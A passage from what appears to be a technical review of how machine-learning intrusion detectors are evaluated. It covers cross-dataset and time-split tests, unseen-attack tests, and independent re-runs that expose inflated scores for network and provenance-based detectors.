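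Many conferences also offer artifact review, in which volunteers try to run the code and data behind a paper. *Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs* (2026) cites an earlier check of AI-based security papers in which only 46 percent of the supplied artifacts ran. But running the code confirms only that it produces the published score. For example, MAGIC's released model reproduces its reported CADETS result, which benefits from a threshold chosen with the test labels. Reviewers would have to read the code and compare it with the paper to notice how the threshold was chosen.

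## Tests on other networks, later traffic and unseen attacks

A researcher can report every run, share the code and set the threshold in advance, but still test the detector only on the network that supplied its training data. An organisation may then install the detector on a different network, the organisation's traffic may change as people adopt new programs, and attackers may use methods that the training data did not include.

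In a cross-dataset test, researchers train a detector on one dataset and test it, without retraining, on another from a different network. In a split by time, they train on the earlier part of a recording and test on the later part. In a leave-one-family-out test, they remove one kind of attack, such as port scans, from the training data, check whether the detector still flags it, and repeat this for each kind. These tests overlap in practice, because a dataset from another network usually contains different attacks too, and the later days of most benchmarks contain attacks that the earlier days lack.

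### From one dataset to another

Cantone, Marrocco and Bria (2024), in *On the Cross-Dataset Generalization of Machine Learning for Network Intrusion Detection*, used two pairs of datasets. The first pair is CIC-IDS2017 and CSE-CIC-IDS2018 as their makers released them. The second, LycoS-IDS2017 and LycoS-Unicas-IDS2018, comes from the same raw recordings, processed with a more accurate flow-extraction tool and relabeled. They trained a decision tree, a random forest, XGBoost and linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which separates the classes with a flat boundary. They used a random 80/20 split for tests within a single dataset.

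Their main score was the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), the correlation between alerts and labels:

MCC = (TP · TN − FP · FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is 1 for a perfect detector, 0 for one that does no better than chance, and negative for one that does worse. A detector with 1,960 true positives, 80 false positives, 40 false negatives and 7,920 true negatives has an MCC of 0.96.

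| Trained on | Average MCC, same dataset | Average MCC, other dataset in the pair | ROC AUC, other dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS2017 | 0.91 | 0.31 | 0.59–0.82 |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | 0.91 | 0.40 | 0.58–0.85 |
| LycoS-IDS2017 | 0.98 | 0.03 | 0.53–0.65 |
| LycoS-Unicas-IDS2018 | 0.98 | 0.35 | 0.50–0.92 |

Cantone and colleagues report an average MCC of 0.946 within a dataset and 0.294 across datasets. The second figure includes one model's MCC of −0.153 as a positive value, and with the correct sign it is 0.274. They describe the cross-dataset results as largely at chance level, which is accurate for training on LycoS-IDS2017 but too harsh for the other three training datasets, where most models ranked attacks above benign traffic more often than not. The average ROC AUC across datasets was 0.70, which is still far too low for practical use. If attack and benign scores both followed normal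 distributions with the same spread, a detector with this AUC would catch about 6 percent of attacks at a false positive rate of 1 percent.

Some of the drop comes from attacks that only one dataset contains. Port scans make up 36 percent of the attack flows in LycoS-IDS2017 but do not occur in its 2018 counterpart. In the 2018 dataset, 29 percent of the attack flows come from HOIC, a flooding tool that does not appear in the 2017 data. To remove this effect, Cantone and colleagues also trained and tested on one kind of attack at a time. For seven kinds, 40 of the 112 combinations of model and datasets had an MCC above 0.5, but none did for the other five, which include all the web attacks. These scores are the best of three runs, so typical results would be somewhat worse.

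Results often depended on which dataset was used for training. Models trained on password guessing against the file-transfer server in CIC-IDS2017 recognised it in the 2018 data, but models trained on the 2018 version had an MCC below 0.01 on the 2017 one. Cantone and colleagues blame attack records that are too uniform. LycoS-Unicas-IDS2018 has 105,550 flows from the denial-of-service tool Slowhttptest, but only 56 are distinct. In the same dataset, every flow from the flooding tool LOIC has a mean packet length of exactly 140.571429 bytes, whereas the mean lengths in the 2017 flows form three clusters. The testbed operators apparently ran the tool with one fixed setting in 2018, so a model trained on that data learns to recognise that setting.

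The Slowloris results support this explanation. Slowloris was the only attack whose flows had a similar distribution in both years, and with two features per attack, its MCC fell by 39 percent on average across datasets, compared with 84 percent for the other attacks. One attack is weak evidence, but the feature counts also fit this explanation. In 11 of 16 experiments, the best cross-dataset score came from using three to five of the 77 features, presumably because a model with few features is less able to fit the details of one testbed.

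Rebuilding the datasets to correct their faults raised scores when models were trained and tested on the same dataset, but lowered them when models were trained on one dataset and tested on the other. This may be because the same flow program left the same faults in both original datasets, so a model could use what it learned about them in one dataset to classify traffic in the other.

### When the same column means different things

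A transfer test can also fail for a reason unrelated to attacks. In *Cross-datasets evaluation of machine learning models for intrusion detection systems*, Al-Riyami, Lisitsa and Coenen started from their earlier finding that models with an F1 of about 99 percent on one dataset reached at most 36 percent when trained on NSL-KDD and tested on gureKDD, or the reverse. Most scored below 10 percent.

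Al-Riyami and colleagues traced the drop by training a random forest of 5,000 trees and comparing the features used by its best and worst trees on the other dataset. The cause was the service column. NSL-KDD has 70 service names and gureKDD has 24, and web traffic labelled "http" in gureKDD has four different names in NSL-KDD, depending on the port. What a model learned from one set of names did not apply to the other. They renamed the services in gureKDD to match and repeated the test with 18 models.

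After the correction, the best model trained on NSL-KDD had an F1 of 99.6 percent on gureKDD, and the best one trained on gureKDD had 95.1 percent on NSL-KDD. The second direction gives the cleaner comparison, and there the F1 of random forests rose from 4 percent to between 91 and 93 percent. In the first direction, the accuracy and F1 figures imply that attacks went from less than 4 percent of the test records before the correction to more than half afterwards, which would raise F1 on its own. The new models still made so few errors that the renaming must account for most of the gain.

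Performance recovered much less fully when the models had to name the category of attack. Among models trained on NSL-KDD, the best F1 scores were 0.98 for denial of service, 0.75 for probing, 0.46 for break-ins from a remote machine and 0.34 for users gaining administrator rights. The two datasets are also more alike than data from two unrelated networks would be, because gureKDD's makers followed the KDD99 specification and the datasets share many attacks. The result is therefore a reason to run transfer tests carefully, but only weak evidence that detectors trained on one network work on another.

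### Industrial networks

Hakim, Uddin and Anich (2026), in *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks*, studied models small enough to run on industrial devices. They trained a decision tree and three neural networks on Edge-IIoTset, a testbed dataset with 14 kinds of attack. They then tested the models on Gotham 2025, which covers 104 smart devices, and WUSTL-IIoT-2021, which comes from a testbed for industrial control systems. Because the three datasets had so few fields in common, they reduced each record to 16 yes-or-no inputs representing four TCP flags, the protocol, and a rough category for each of the two ports.

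| Test data | Share of attacks | F1 of the four models | F1 from flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge-IIoTset (home network) | about 50% | 0.97 | 0.67 |
| Gotham 2025 | 10.6% | 0.18–0.28 | 0.19 |
| WUSTL-IIoT-2021 | 7.3% | 0.09–0.13 | 0.14 |

On WUSTL-IIoT-2021, the models did worse than a program that flags every record. Judging by their scores, they flagged 98 or 99 percent of the benign flows but only 67 to 98 percent of the attacks. Some of this is probably because the dataset has no TCP flags. Hakim and colleagues filled the four inputs for them with zeros and did not test how much this affected the results.

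They also report that balancing the classes can reverse which network looks harder, because the models scored better on WUSTL-IIoT-2021 than on Gotham in the samples they call balanced. However, the accuracy, precision and detection rate in those samples imply that attacks made up about 37 percent of the WUSTL records and 10 percent of the Gotham records, so neither sample was balanced. The base-rate formula predicts this reversal.

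Destination ports were grouped into four broad ranges to test whether memorised port numbers caused the failure. The models failed anyway, and the explanation method SHAP showed that they still relied heavily on port information. Five port categories accounted for 83 percent of the total importance in the decision tree and 73 percent in one of the neural networks. The tree's most important input was the absence of a destination port, which applied to 40.5 percent of the attack records on the home network, 0.42 percent in Gotham and 0.09 percent in WUSTL-IIoT-2021.

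This shows that a coarser feature can still be a shortcut, but measuring how much of the drop the ports caused would take a run without port inputs. Half of the 16 inputs described ports, which left the models only eight others to learn from.

Hakim and colleagues then gave the models some labelled Gotham records. The decision tree's F1 rose from 0.17 to 0.64, but only with 14,805 records. A recurrent network reached 0.59 with 2,961 records but fell to 0.43 with 14,805. A second neural network improved slightly, and a third did not improve. The tree may have done better because Hakim and colleagues retrained it on the old and new data together but adjusted the neural networks on the new records alone. None of the models came near 0.97. If flows from the same attacks were in both the adaptation and test records, even these gains are overstated.

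### Vehicle networks

The electronic units in a car exchange messages over a shared line called the CAN bus, which has no built-in security. Koltai, Ács and Gazdag (2026), in *CAN We Trust Your Results?*, ran five published detection methods on seven public datasets of CAN traffic. Unlike in the experiments above, each method learned the normal traffic of each vehicle afresh, then flagged departures from it. The experiment therefore tests whether a method works across vehicles when retrained for each one, not whether a model trained on one vehicle works on others.

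Each method did well on the datasets its inventors had used, but the methods' ranking changed from one dataset to the next. A method based on the order of messages had an MCC of 0.996 on one dataset and between 0.19 and 0.26 on three recordings from another. The clearest comparison is between two cars, an Opel Astra and a Renault Clio, where the attacks were identical and only the normal traffic differed. A method that learns which messages normally occur together had an F1 of 89 percent on the Clio and 30 percent on the Astra, where its balanced accuracy was exactly what guessing would give.

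For methods that output scores, Koltai and colleagues chose the thresholds that gave the best F1 on the test data, so the results for those methods are upper limits. They left most settings at their defaults, but tuning two of the methods hardly improved the results. Every method learned normal traffic locally and some still failed, which is evidence against the idea that such learning is enough.

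### Later traffic

*The Evaluation Protocol Is the Hidden Variable* (2026) compares three ways of dividing CSE-CIC-IDS2018 into 60 percent training and 40 percent test data, using the same features and model settings each time. The first is a random split. The second sorts the flows of each class by time and trains on the earliest 60 percent of each class. The third sorts all the flows by time and trains on the earliest 60 percent overall, so attacks launched on the last days are absent from training. The models classify flows into 15 classes, and the scores are macro-F1.

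| Split | Random forest | LightGBM | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.807 | 0.824 | 0.786 |
| By time within each class | 0.787 | 0.811 | 0.796 |
| By time, all flows together | 0.021 | 0.025 | 0.021 |

The study concludes that unseen attacks, not gradual drift, cause the collapse. It is right about the unseen attacks, since seven attack classes were missing from the training data in the third split. But a model cannot output a class it was never trained on, so each of those classes scores zero even if the model flags all of its flows as some other attack. The figure of 0.02 therefore understates how well the models would raise alerts.

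*Feature Selection Versus Feature Extraction* avoids this problem by classifying records only as attack or benign. On ToN-IoT, a decision tree's macro-F1 fell from 86.8 percent with a random split to 58.0 percent with a single split by time, which left 45.6 percent of the test records in attack classes absent from training. This drop is large, but much smaller than the one from 0.81 to 0.02.

The claim that gradual drift is mild also needs qualifying. Most attacks in CSE-CIC-IDS2018 ran in one or two sessions, so the earliest 60 percent and latest 40 percent of a class are often parts of the same campaign. Like the random split, the second split therefore puts near-copies in both the training and test data. A ten-day recording also cannot show how traffic changes over months.

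*Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* found a small effect in the same kind of split on corrected CIC-IDS2017. When the training data included the earliest 70 percent of each attack family, three models still detected 96.2 to 99.8 percent of the later attack flows. However, thresholds set for a false positive rate of 1 percent gave 1.4 to 1.6 percent on the later benign traffic, an increase of about half within a single week. For industrial systems, *Recording-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal OT Intrusion Detection* (2026) recommends using only earlier data for every step, including scaling and choosing the threshold.

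### What recalibration can repair

*The Evaluation Protocol Is the Hidden Variable* also trained a random forest on the benign and DDoS flows of CSE-CIC-IDS2018 and tested it on two recording days of CIC-DDoS2019. Matching columns by name gave only 24 common features because the two releases spell some feature names differently, so the columns were also matched by meaning, which gave 45. With these 45 features, the MCC was −0.04 on one day and −0.08 on the other because the model classified almost all flows as benign.

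To measure how far the features had moved, the study used the population stability index. It divides each feature's range into ten bins, compares the share of training flows p with the share of new flows q in each bin, and adds up

(p − q) · ln(p / q).

A bin that held 10 percent of the training flows and holds 30 percent of the new ones contributes 0.22. By convention, a total of 0.25 or more counts as severe drift, and 36 of the 45 features exceeded it. The comparison is extreme because CIC-DDoS2019 consists almost entirely of kinds of floods that the earlier dataset lacks, so much of the drift reflects a change in the attacks rather than in ordinary traffic.

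The study then recalibrated the model with labelled flows from the start of each day. Recalibration adjusts how the model's scores translate into probabilities without retraining it. On the first day, the MCC never rose above 0.26. On the second, it reached 0.71 after recalibration with the first 1 percent of the flows. The model already ranked attacks well on the second day and only needed a different threshold, but its ranking on the first day was too poor for any threshold to fix. A standard measure of how reliable the probabilities were improved greatly on both days, so an operator who watched only that measure would have thought the model was fixed on both. Even on the second day, the recalibrated model had a false positive rate of 18 percent, which would overwhelm analysts with false alarms on a network where attacks are rare.

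### Attacks missing from the training data

Leave-one-family-out tests are easier to interpret because they keep the network and the recording the same. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, published in November 2026, ran them on the corrected CIC-IDS2017 after removing duplicates. It set each threshold to give a 1 percent false positive rate on benign validation flows and averaged the results of five runs. The two neural networks were a convolutional network and an FT-Transformer, which applies the attention mechanism of language models to tables of numbers. The table gives the share of attack flows that each model detected.

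| Family left out of training | Random forest | XGBoost | Convolutional network | FT-Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random split) | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| DoS | 98.8% | 97.9% | 4.3% | 3.8% |
| DDoS | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Port scan | 48.1% | 9.7% | 5.8% | 6.9% |
| Password guessing | 57.3% | 4.2% | 0.0% | 2.3% |
| Botnet | 94.0% | 20.6% | 28.5% | 17.6% |
| Web attacks | 58.8% | 8.7% | 16.3% | 6.2% |
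| Average of the six families | 76.2% | 40.2% | 25.8% | 22.8% |

Four models scored almost the same on known attacks but differed by more than 50 points on new ones. Every model caught DDoS floods, probably because these floods resemble the denial-of-service attacks that were still in the training data. If one attack flow in five came from a new family, XGBoost would detect about 88 percent of attack flows overall, and nearly all the attacks it missed would be from the new family.

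Detection rates also varied widely between runs, which the averages don't show. The random forest detected more than 80 percent of the port scans in two runs and about 25 percent in the other three. The FT-Transformer detected 88 percent of the botnet flows in one run and none in the other four. A detector could catch or miss a whole attack family depending on which flows were sampled for training. The botnet and web rows are the least reliable because they are based on only 221 and 32 test flows per run.

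ROC AUC was again misleading, as XGBoost scored 0.949 on unseen port scans but detected only 10 percent of them at the chosen threshold. On a sample of the corrected CSE-CIC-IDS2018, average detection of unseen families was higher for the tree models, at 83.3 percent for the random forest and 71.0 percent for XGBoost, but it was still only 28.5 percent for the convolutional network.

The paper originally set out to test an easier substitute for new attacks, in which researchers slightly alter known attacks and treat them as new. All four models still detected at least 90.9 percent of attack flows after moderate alterations, including alterations designed to evade them. An altered attack stays close to the original, so detecting it is poor evidence that a model can detect a different family of attacks.

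Anomaly detectors, for which every attack is new, caught few attacks at the same 1 percent false positive rate. An isolation forest detected 10.5 percent of the attack flows on average, and an autoencoder detected 4.6 percent. *Robust Anomaly Detection in Network Traffic* (2025) reports better detection on CIC-IDS2017 with another anomaly detector, the local outlier factor. It had high recall on unknown attacks, while two supervised neural networks missed most of them, but it also raised many false alarms. The two results are consistent if its higher recall came from accepting more alerts.

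Two papers offer different explanations for why detectors catch some unseen attacks and miss others. *A False Sense of Security?* (2022) tested three classifiers for industrial networks, which largely missed attacks left out of training. The ones they caught mostly overlapped with attacks they had trained on. *When Calibrated Detectors Meet New Attacks* found that detection failed badly on the attack family that was hardest to separate from benign traffic, not the one least like the other attacks. Both can be true, because a model will classify a new attack as benign if it resembles ordinary traffic more than it resembles any known attack.

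In *Evaluating ML-based Intrusion Detection Systems* (September 2026), Spanos and Kantzavelou reach a similar conclusion from an experiment on unseen attacks. They varied the number of features under two procedures and in two settings. They argue that near-perfect scores create an "illusion of model efficacy" and are less valuable when the attacks are new, and they propose seven criteria for evaluating ML-based intrusion detectors.

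### Whether these tests are fair

Someone who runs a detector could object that cross-dataset tests measure something users do not need, because an organisation would train the detector on its own traffic, with its own mix of ports, machines and programs, rather than on another network's. The tests may not even measure how well a detector transfers between networks, since inconsistent names in one column were enough to produce most of the drop in the KDD experiments.

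The second part of the objection is right about poorly matched datasets, but it does not explain the results of Cantone and colleagues. In each pair of datasets they used, the same program had computed the same features for both, and detection still collapsed. Labelling errors are a more plausible explanation, because the labels came from an attack schedule with known errors.

The first part depends on where the labelled attacks come from. Supervised detectors need examples of attacks, and most organisations have few confirmed ones on their own network. They can stage attacks, which creates testbed artifacts, or use attacks recorded elsewhere, which brings back the transfer problem. An anomaly detector needs only local benign traffic, but the vehicle results show that a method can learn local traffic and still fail. Training locally also doesn't help with attacks that appear later, and the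 leave-one-family-out tests found the largest losses on such unseen attacks.

Transfer can succeed when the training data is varied enough. The netUnicorn researchers reached F1 scores of 0.92 to 0.95 on commercial cloud networks after revising their campus recordings twice. Campos's random forest did about as well on a new network as on a new campaign, although both scores were low.

### What each test can show

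A cross-dataset test is most informative when the detector passes, because shortcuts are unlikely to produce a good score on a network with different machines, attack tools and operators. A pass means less when both datasets come from the same laboratory, as the CIC datasets do, because they can share tools and faults. A failure is harder to interpret, since the network, the attacks, the labels and the meaning of the columns may all have changed. Researchers can narrow down the cause by training and testing on the second dataset alone with only the shared features, which shows whether those features contain enough information, and by repeating the transfer for each attack that occurs in both datasets.

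Researchers can split traffic by time in two ways. Cutting the whole recording at one point mimics deployment, but it mixes the effects of new attacks with those of changes in ordinary traffic, as happened when Bouke's group trained on four days of CIC-IDS2017 and tested on the fifth. Splitting each class by time keeps new attack types out of the test set, but it needs several campaigns per class, or both parts will come from the same one. Neither method can show much about long-term drift when the recording lasts only five or ten days.

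Leaving an attack family out of training isolates the effect of a new attack, but the result depends on how researchers group the attacks. The November study counted DoS and DDoS as separate families, so it credited its models with perfect detection of "unseen" floods after they had trained on similar ones. The test can also overstate a detector's ability, because the attacks in a testbed often come from the same few machines. A model that has learned to recognise those machines by their TCP window size will flag the held-out family too. An organisation that trains on its own traffic would learn most from combining the tests. It would train on earlier traffic with one family left out, fix the threshold, and then measure detection and false alarms on later traffic.

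## Independent re-runs of published detectors

Researchers can also check a published detector by running its code. Teams that have tried this since 2024 found that many of the programs would not start, and that the scores of the rest depended heavily on how the original researchers had counted correct alerts.

### Network detectors

Hesford, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Expectations Versus Reality*, examined 15 detectors from research papers and public code collections and could use only four. They made small repairs, such as updating old library versions and correcting file paths, but eight detectors still stopped with an error or ran out of memory, often because their developers had not recorded which library versions the code needed. Another came without code. Of the other two, one was not a standalone detector, and the group could not confirm that the other, Suricata, used machine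 learning. The group contacted the developers about the failures, without success.

The share across the whole literature is probably lower than four out of 15, because Hesford's group preferred recent papers with public code. However, someone with more time could have repaired more of the programs.

The four that ran were Kitsune, its successor HELAD, a three-layer neural network first tested on KDD99, and Slips, an open-source program. Hesford and colleagues left them on their default settings and got these F1 scores:

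| Dataset | Kitsune | HELAD | Neural network | Slips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNSW-NB15 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| BoT-IoT | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| CIC-IDS2017 | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Stratosphere (smart devices) | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| Mirai recording | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.03 |

They called the neural network the most versatile because it had the highest average, 0.85, but its other scores show that it flagged every record. On all five datasets its detection rate was 1 and its accuracy equalled its precision. With no missed attacks, accuracy is (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP) and precision is TP / (TP + FP), which are equal only if TN or FP is zero. Precision was below 1, so FP was not zero and TN must have been, at least to the three decimals given. The network's F1 is therefore only the baseline that any program gets by flagging every record. It did badly on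 Stratosphere only because attacks made up 21 percent of the records there, against more than 90 percent on the other datasets.

F1 scores in the same row of the table are not comparable, because the detectors were tested on different mixes of traffic. Their accuracy, precision and detection rate on CIC-IDS2017 imply that attacks made up 0.5 percent of the test traffic for Kitsune, 56 percent for HELAD and 98 percent for the neural network. Hesford's group had to convert each dataset into the format that each detector reads, and randomly sampled the larger ones, which may explain the differences.

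Kitsune's failure on CIC-IDS2017 does not depend on the mix of benign and attack records, because it flagged about 45 percent of the benign ones. On the Mirai recording, which its inventors published, its alerts were almost all correct and it caught 88 percent of the attacks, although a plain packet count had beaten it there. The contrast may exaggerate Kitsune's weakness, since its features summarise recent packets and random sampling removes some of them. Retuning it for each network might also have helped.

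Network detectors that treat machines as nodes in a graph and the traffic between them as edges have similar problems. *Are We There Yet?* (2025) reports difficulty reproducing these detectors' results, especially their false positive rates.

### How provenance-based detectors work

Provenance-based detectors, which monitor a single computer, have had the most thorough re-runs. Researchers design them to catch skilled attackers who stay hidden for a long time. These detectors analyze a provenance graph, which records how information moved through the machine. Its nodes are processes, files and network connections, and its edges are system calls, such as a process reading a file.

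Most of the detectors train only on benign activity. A neural network learns to predict some part of the graph, such as the type of system call that links a process to a file. After training, the detector treats a large prediction error as a sign of an unusual interaction, and flags the nodes involved if the error passes a threshold. Many systems use graph neural networks, which combine information about each node with information about its neighbours.

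The usual test data comes from exercises that DARPA ran in 2018 and 2019, in which attackers broke into computers that were also running simulated everyday activity. The recordings include CADETS, THEIA and Trace.

### What near-perfect scores counted

Published scores for these detectors are often near-perfect, but they depend on which nodes count as malicious. Bilot and Pasquier (2025), in *Toward Practical and Usable Provenance-based Intrusion Detection Systems*, describe three generous methods. Some researchers label every node within two steps of an attack node as malicious. Others score whole batches of events, so benign events that happen at the same time as an attack count as part of it. Others label everything that descends from a compromised process, including its normal work. Earlier studies labelled thousands of nodes per recording as malicious. The team that built Orthrus, a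 newer detector, compared the documentation with the data by hand and found between 41 and 123.

In *Where the Numbers Come From*, Moon, Kim and Pyeon ran several detectors' released models with the original code. They calculated precision by each detector's own method, then counted how many alerts were on nodes in the Orthrus list.

| Detector and recording | Alerts | Precision by its own method | Alerts on nodes in the Orthrus list |
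|---|---|---|---|
| Flash, CADETS | 19,774 | 0.928 | 20 |
| MAGIC, CADETS | 13,575 | 0.944 | 8 |
| ThreaTrace, CADETS | 994 | 0.938 | 9 |
| Flash, THEIA | 24,996 | 0.989 | 3 |
| MAGIC, THEIA | 25,774 | 0.982 | 60 |

MAGIC's published precision was reproducible, but its 13,575 alerts on CADETS included only eight of the nodes that the Orthrus team considers malicious.

ThreaTrace's precision of 0.938 does not measure how accurate its alerts were, even by its own labels. Only seven of its 994 alerts were on its list of 12,852 malicious nodes, fewer than the roughly 36 expected from picking 994 nodes at random. The scoring program then counted every malicious node within two steps of a detected one as detected, which raised the seven hits to 12,847. It also discarded false alarms within two steps of a malicious node, which reduced them from 987 to 843. The precision was calculated as 12,847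 / (12,847 + 843), although ThreaTrace never flagged most of the nodes counted as detected.

When scored against the Orthrus list, however, the same 994 alerts did about 70 times better than random picks, because only 46 nodes on that list were in the recording. Whether ThreaTrace performs better than chance on CADETS depends on which list is right, and Moon's group did not try to settle that.

In the CADETS and THEIA graphs, being close to an attack is so common that it is weak evidence of a useful alert, even though an analyst who looks around an alert may find the attack next to it. Moon's group tested this with Velox, another provenance-based detector. On CADETS, 79 percent of its false alarms were within two steps of a malicious node, but so were 82 percent of similar benign nodes that it had not flagged. On THEIA, the figures were 85 and 71 percent.

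The released models also performed unusually well. Moon's group retrained Flash, MAGIC and ThreaTrace five times each on CADETS, and Flash five times on THEIA. Scored by the detectors' own methods, 19 of the 20 new models had lower precision than the corresponding released model. ThreaTrace's new models had precision between 0.70 and 0.84, compared with 0.938 for the released one. The original researchers may have released their best run, but small differences in the training set-up could also explain the gap.

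### Rebuilding eight systems

In *On the Reproducibility of Provenance-based Intrusion Detection that uses Deep Learning*, Abrar, Shamail and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce eight provenance-based systems from leading venues. They ran into incomplete or broken code, missing documentation, datasets that were no longer available, preprocessing that was not described and inconsistent accounts of the experiments.

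Bilot, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Sometimes Simpler is Better*, avoided some of these obstacles by rebuilding eight systems in one framework. They identified nine shortcomings. Six of them can be fixed with better experiments or small changes to a system:

- alerts that cover whole neighbourhoods or graphs, which leave analysts thousands of items to check
- measures that do not count how many separate attacks a system found
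- thresholds that researchers set by hand
- rival systems left untuned while the new system gets extensive tuning
- no report of how much scores vary between runs
- text features trained partly on the test data.

The remaining three, needless complexity, poor scalability and lack of real-time detection, come from the designs themselves.

To test whether the complexity was necessary, Bilot and colleagues built Velox. It uses word2vec, a standard method that gives similar words similar numbers, to turn the text describing two nodes, such as a file path and a command line, into lists of numbers. A small neural network then predicts the type of system call between the nodes without using the rest of the graph. Velox had the highest attack detection precision (ADP) on five of seven DARPA recordings. ADP is the area under a curve that plots the share of attacks found against precision, and its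 maximum is 1. On CADETS, only Velox and the more complex Orthrus came close to 1.

Those are best-case scores. According to the *USENIX Security ’25 Artifact Appendix* to the paper, the claim about Velox is based on the best ADP, and scores vary so much between runs that exact reproduction is "very unlikely". Using the best run also favours detectors whose scores vary widely. The result still counts against complex designs, because their best runs did not beat a small network's on most recordings.

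Moon's group later found a fault in Velox's released code. Before training, the program is meant to average the copies of each node's features in a batch of events. It added the average from the node's appearances as a source to the sum from its appearances as a destination, then divided only by the number of destination appearances, d. A node with features x therefore reached the network as

(x + d · x) / d = (1 + 1/d) · x.

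The features of a node that appeared once as a destination doubled, while those of a node that appeared 100 times rose by 1 percent. The network therefore received information about how busy each node was, although its designers meant it to use only descriptions of the nodes.

Moon's group retrained Velox with and without the fault. When the only feature was the type of node (process, file or connection), correcting the fault lowered the average ADP from 0.220 to 0.001 on CADETS and from 0.647 to 0.0005 on THEIA. With word2vec features, it lowered ADP by 0.376 on CADETS and made no clear difference on THEIA. A small network without a graph component can therefore still compete, but much of the word2vec version's score on CADETS came from the fault.

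### An allowlist of known programs

In *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection*, Guerra, Chapuis and colleagues tested an even simpler detector, which flags any process not on a list of program names and paths seen during training. They compared this allowlist with Velox, Orthrus, MAGIC and their own new model, Theseus, on four recordings from the 2018 exercise.

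They scored only processes, and counted a process as malicious if it lay on a path from the attack's entry point to its final effects. Other processes that the attacker affected counted as neither malicious nor benign. They trained each model with five seeds. They used labelled attacks from an earlier period to choose which saved copy of the model to use, and set the threshold to the highest score of any benign process in the validation data, so nothing from the test period influenced either choice.

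| Recording | Allowlist F1 | Best F1 of Velox, Orthrus and MAGIC | Theseus F1 | ROC AUC of the four models | Their highest average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cadets | 0.021 | 0.007 | 0.000 | 0.773–0.842 | 0.266 |
| FiveDirections | 0.006 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.666–0.943 | 0.007 |
| Trace | 0.107 | 0.000 | 0.008 | 0.868–0.997 | 0.062 |
| Theia | 0.273 | 0.097 | 0.251 | 0.491–0.994 | 0.551 |

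The allowlist had the best F1 and Matthews correlation coefficient on all four recordings. It came first again on two Windows computers from a separate dataset, ATLASv2. But most of its F1 scores are very low. Its precision and F1 on Cadets imply that it found about 1 percent of the malicious processes. On Theia it found about 60 percent, and 18 percent of its alerts were correct. An attacker who uses only programs already installed on the machine would evade it completely.

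ROC AUC is again misleading on Trace because attacks are rare. MAGIC scored 0.997, but its average precision was 0.006. With 100,000 benign processes, a ROC AUC of 0.997 means that about 300 of them, on average, rank above a malicious one.

Part of the allowlist's advantage comes from the cautious threshold, which left most of the learned models raising almost no correct alerts. Multiplying Velox's threshold on Trace by 0.3 raised its F1 to 0.162, above the allowlist's 0.107, and multiplying Theseus's threshold on Theia by 0.6 raised its F1 to 0.623. Those settings came from trying thresholds on the test data, so a defender could not have known to use them. The higher scores still show that the learned models contained useful information that the original threshold did not use.

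Theia is the only one of the four recordings on which a complex model was clearly better at ranking processes. Theseus had an average precision of 0.551 on it, and the next best model had 0.088. Guerra and colleagues suggest that Theia's records contain more information. Their measure is the share of descriptive fields that are filled in, multiplied by the variety of the text in them (its entropy in bits). Theia scored 0.87 × 7.72 = 6.72, while the other three scored between 1.74 and 3.97. In Cadets, nearly 225,000 processes share only 130 different command strings, and in FiveDirections only 3.1 percent of processes have a command line. Four recordings are too few to confirm this explanation, since they also differ in their attacks and everyday activity.

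There is also some doubt about how Theseus's settings were chosen. The main results use extra features, which count each node's connections, on three recordings but not on Theia. On each recording, the setting used is the one with the higher average precision on the test data. Theseus still leads on Theia with the worse setting, scoring 0.312.

### Why re-runs disagree

Re-runs of the same detector can give very different scores. Velox on CADETS is the clearest example.

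| Re-run | Conditions | ADP |
|---|---|---|
| Bilot and colleagues | Best run | Close to 1 |
| Guerra and colleagues | Average of five runs, processes only, saved copy chosen with earlier attacks | 0.87 |
| *Where the Numbers Come From* | Average of 40 runs, all nodes, last saved copy, fault corrected | 0.18 |
| *Where the Numbers Come From* | As above, but ten runs with file paths encoded by hashing instead of word2vec | 1.00 |

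The 0.87 and the 0.18 are based on different lists of malicious nodes and different sets of scored nodes, so they don't contradict each other. Guerra's group also ran Velox with code that may still have contained the fault. The last two rows differ mainly in how the program turned file paths into numbers. Moon's group used word2vec for both Velox and Orthrus in their main comparison, which made the two systems easier to compare but gave Velox a score far below its best on CADETS.

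A rebuilt system may also behave differently from the original. One rebuilt version of ThreaTrace treated a confident, correct prediction as a sign of attack, whereas the original treats it as a sign of normal activity. All 15 of the rebuilt version's runs on the 2018 recordings flagged every node. Someone who saw only the resulting ADP of 0.00 would have blamed ThreaTrace's design.

Default settings can lower a detector's score, as they may have in Hesford's tests, while researchers who build their own model have reason to tune it more than the detectors they compare it with. Guerra's group tried other settings for the older systems and found that none changed their overall conclusions, though they did not search for each system's best possible score.

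Different teams also measure different things. Guerra's group measured how many malicious processes a detector finds, which matters when analysts reconstruct an attack. Bilot's group measured whether it finds each attack at least once with few false alarms, which matters when they only need a warning. On the Cadets recording, 88 percent of Velox's alerts were correct on average, but its F1 was 0.007, so it is good for warning of an attack there but nearly useless for reconstructing one.

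ADP also does not always reflect the analyst's workload. One Orthrus model had an ADP of 0.501, but an analyst going down its ranking would have had to check 6,754 nodes to reach the last attack. The number of false alarms also depends on how much validation data is used to set the threshold. If a detector alerts above the highest of N benign validation scores, and test scores follow the same distribution, each benign test node has a 1 / (N + 1) chance of causing a false alarm. With 280,000 benign test nodes, 140,000 validation nodes would give about two false alarms and 1,000 would give about 280. When Moon's group reduced the validation data for one model on CADETS without changing the model, the median number of false alarms rose from 2 to 464.

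### What shared frameworks settle

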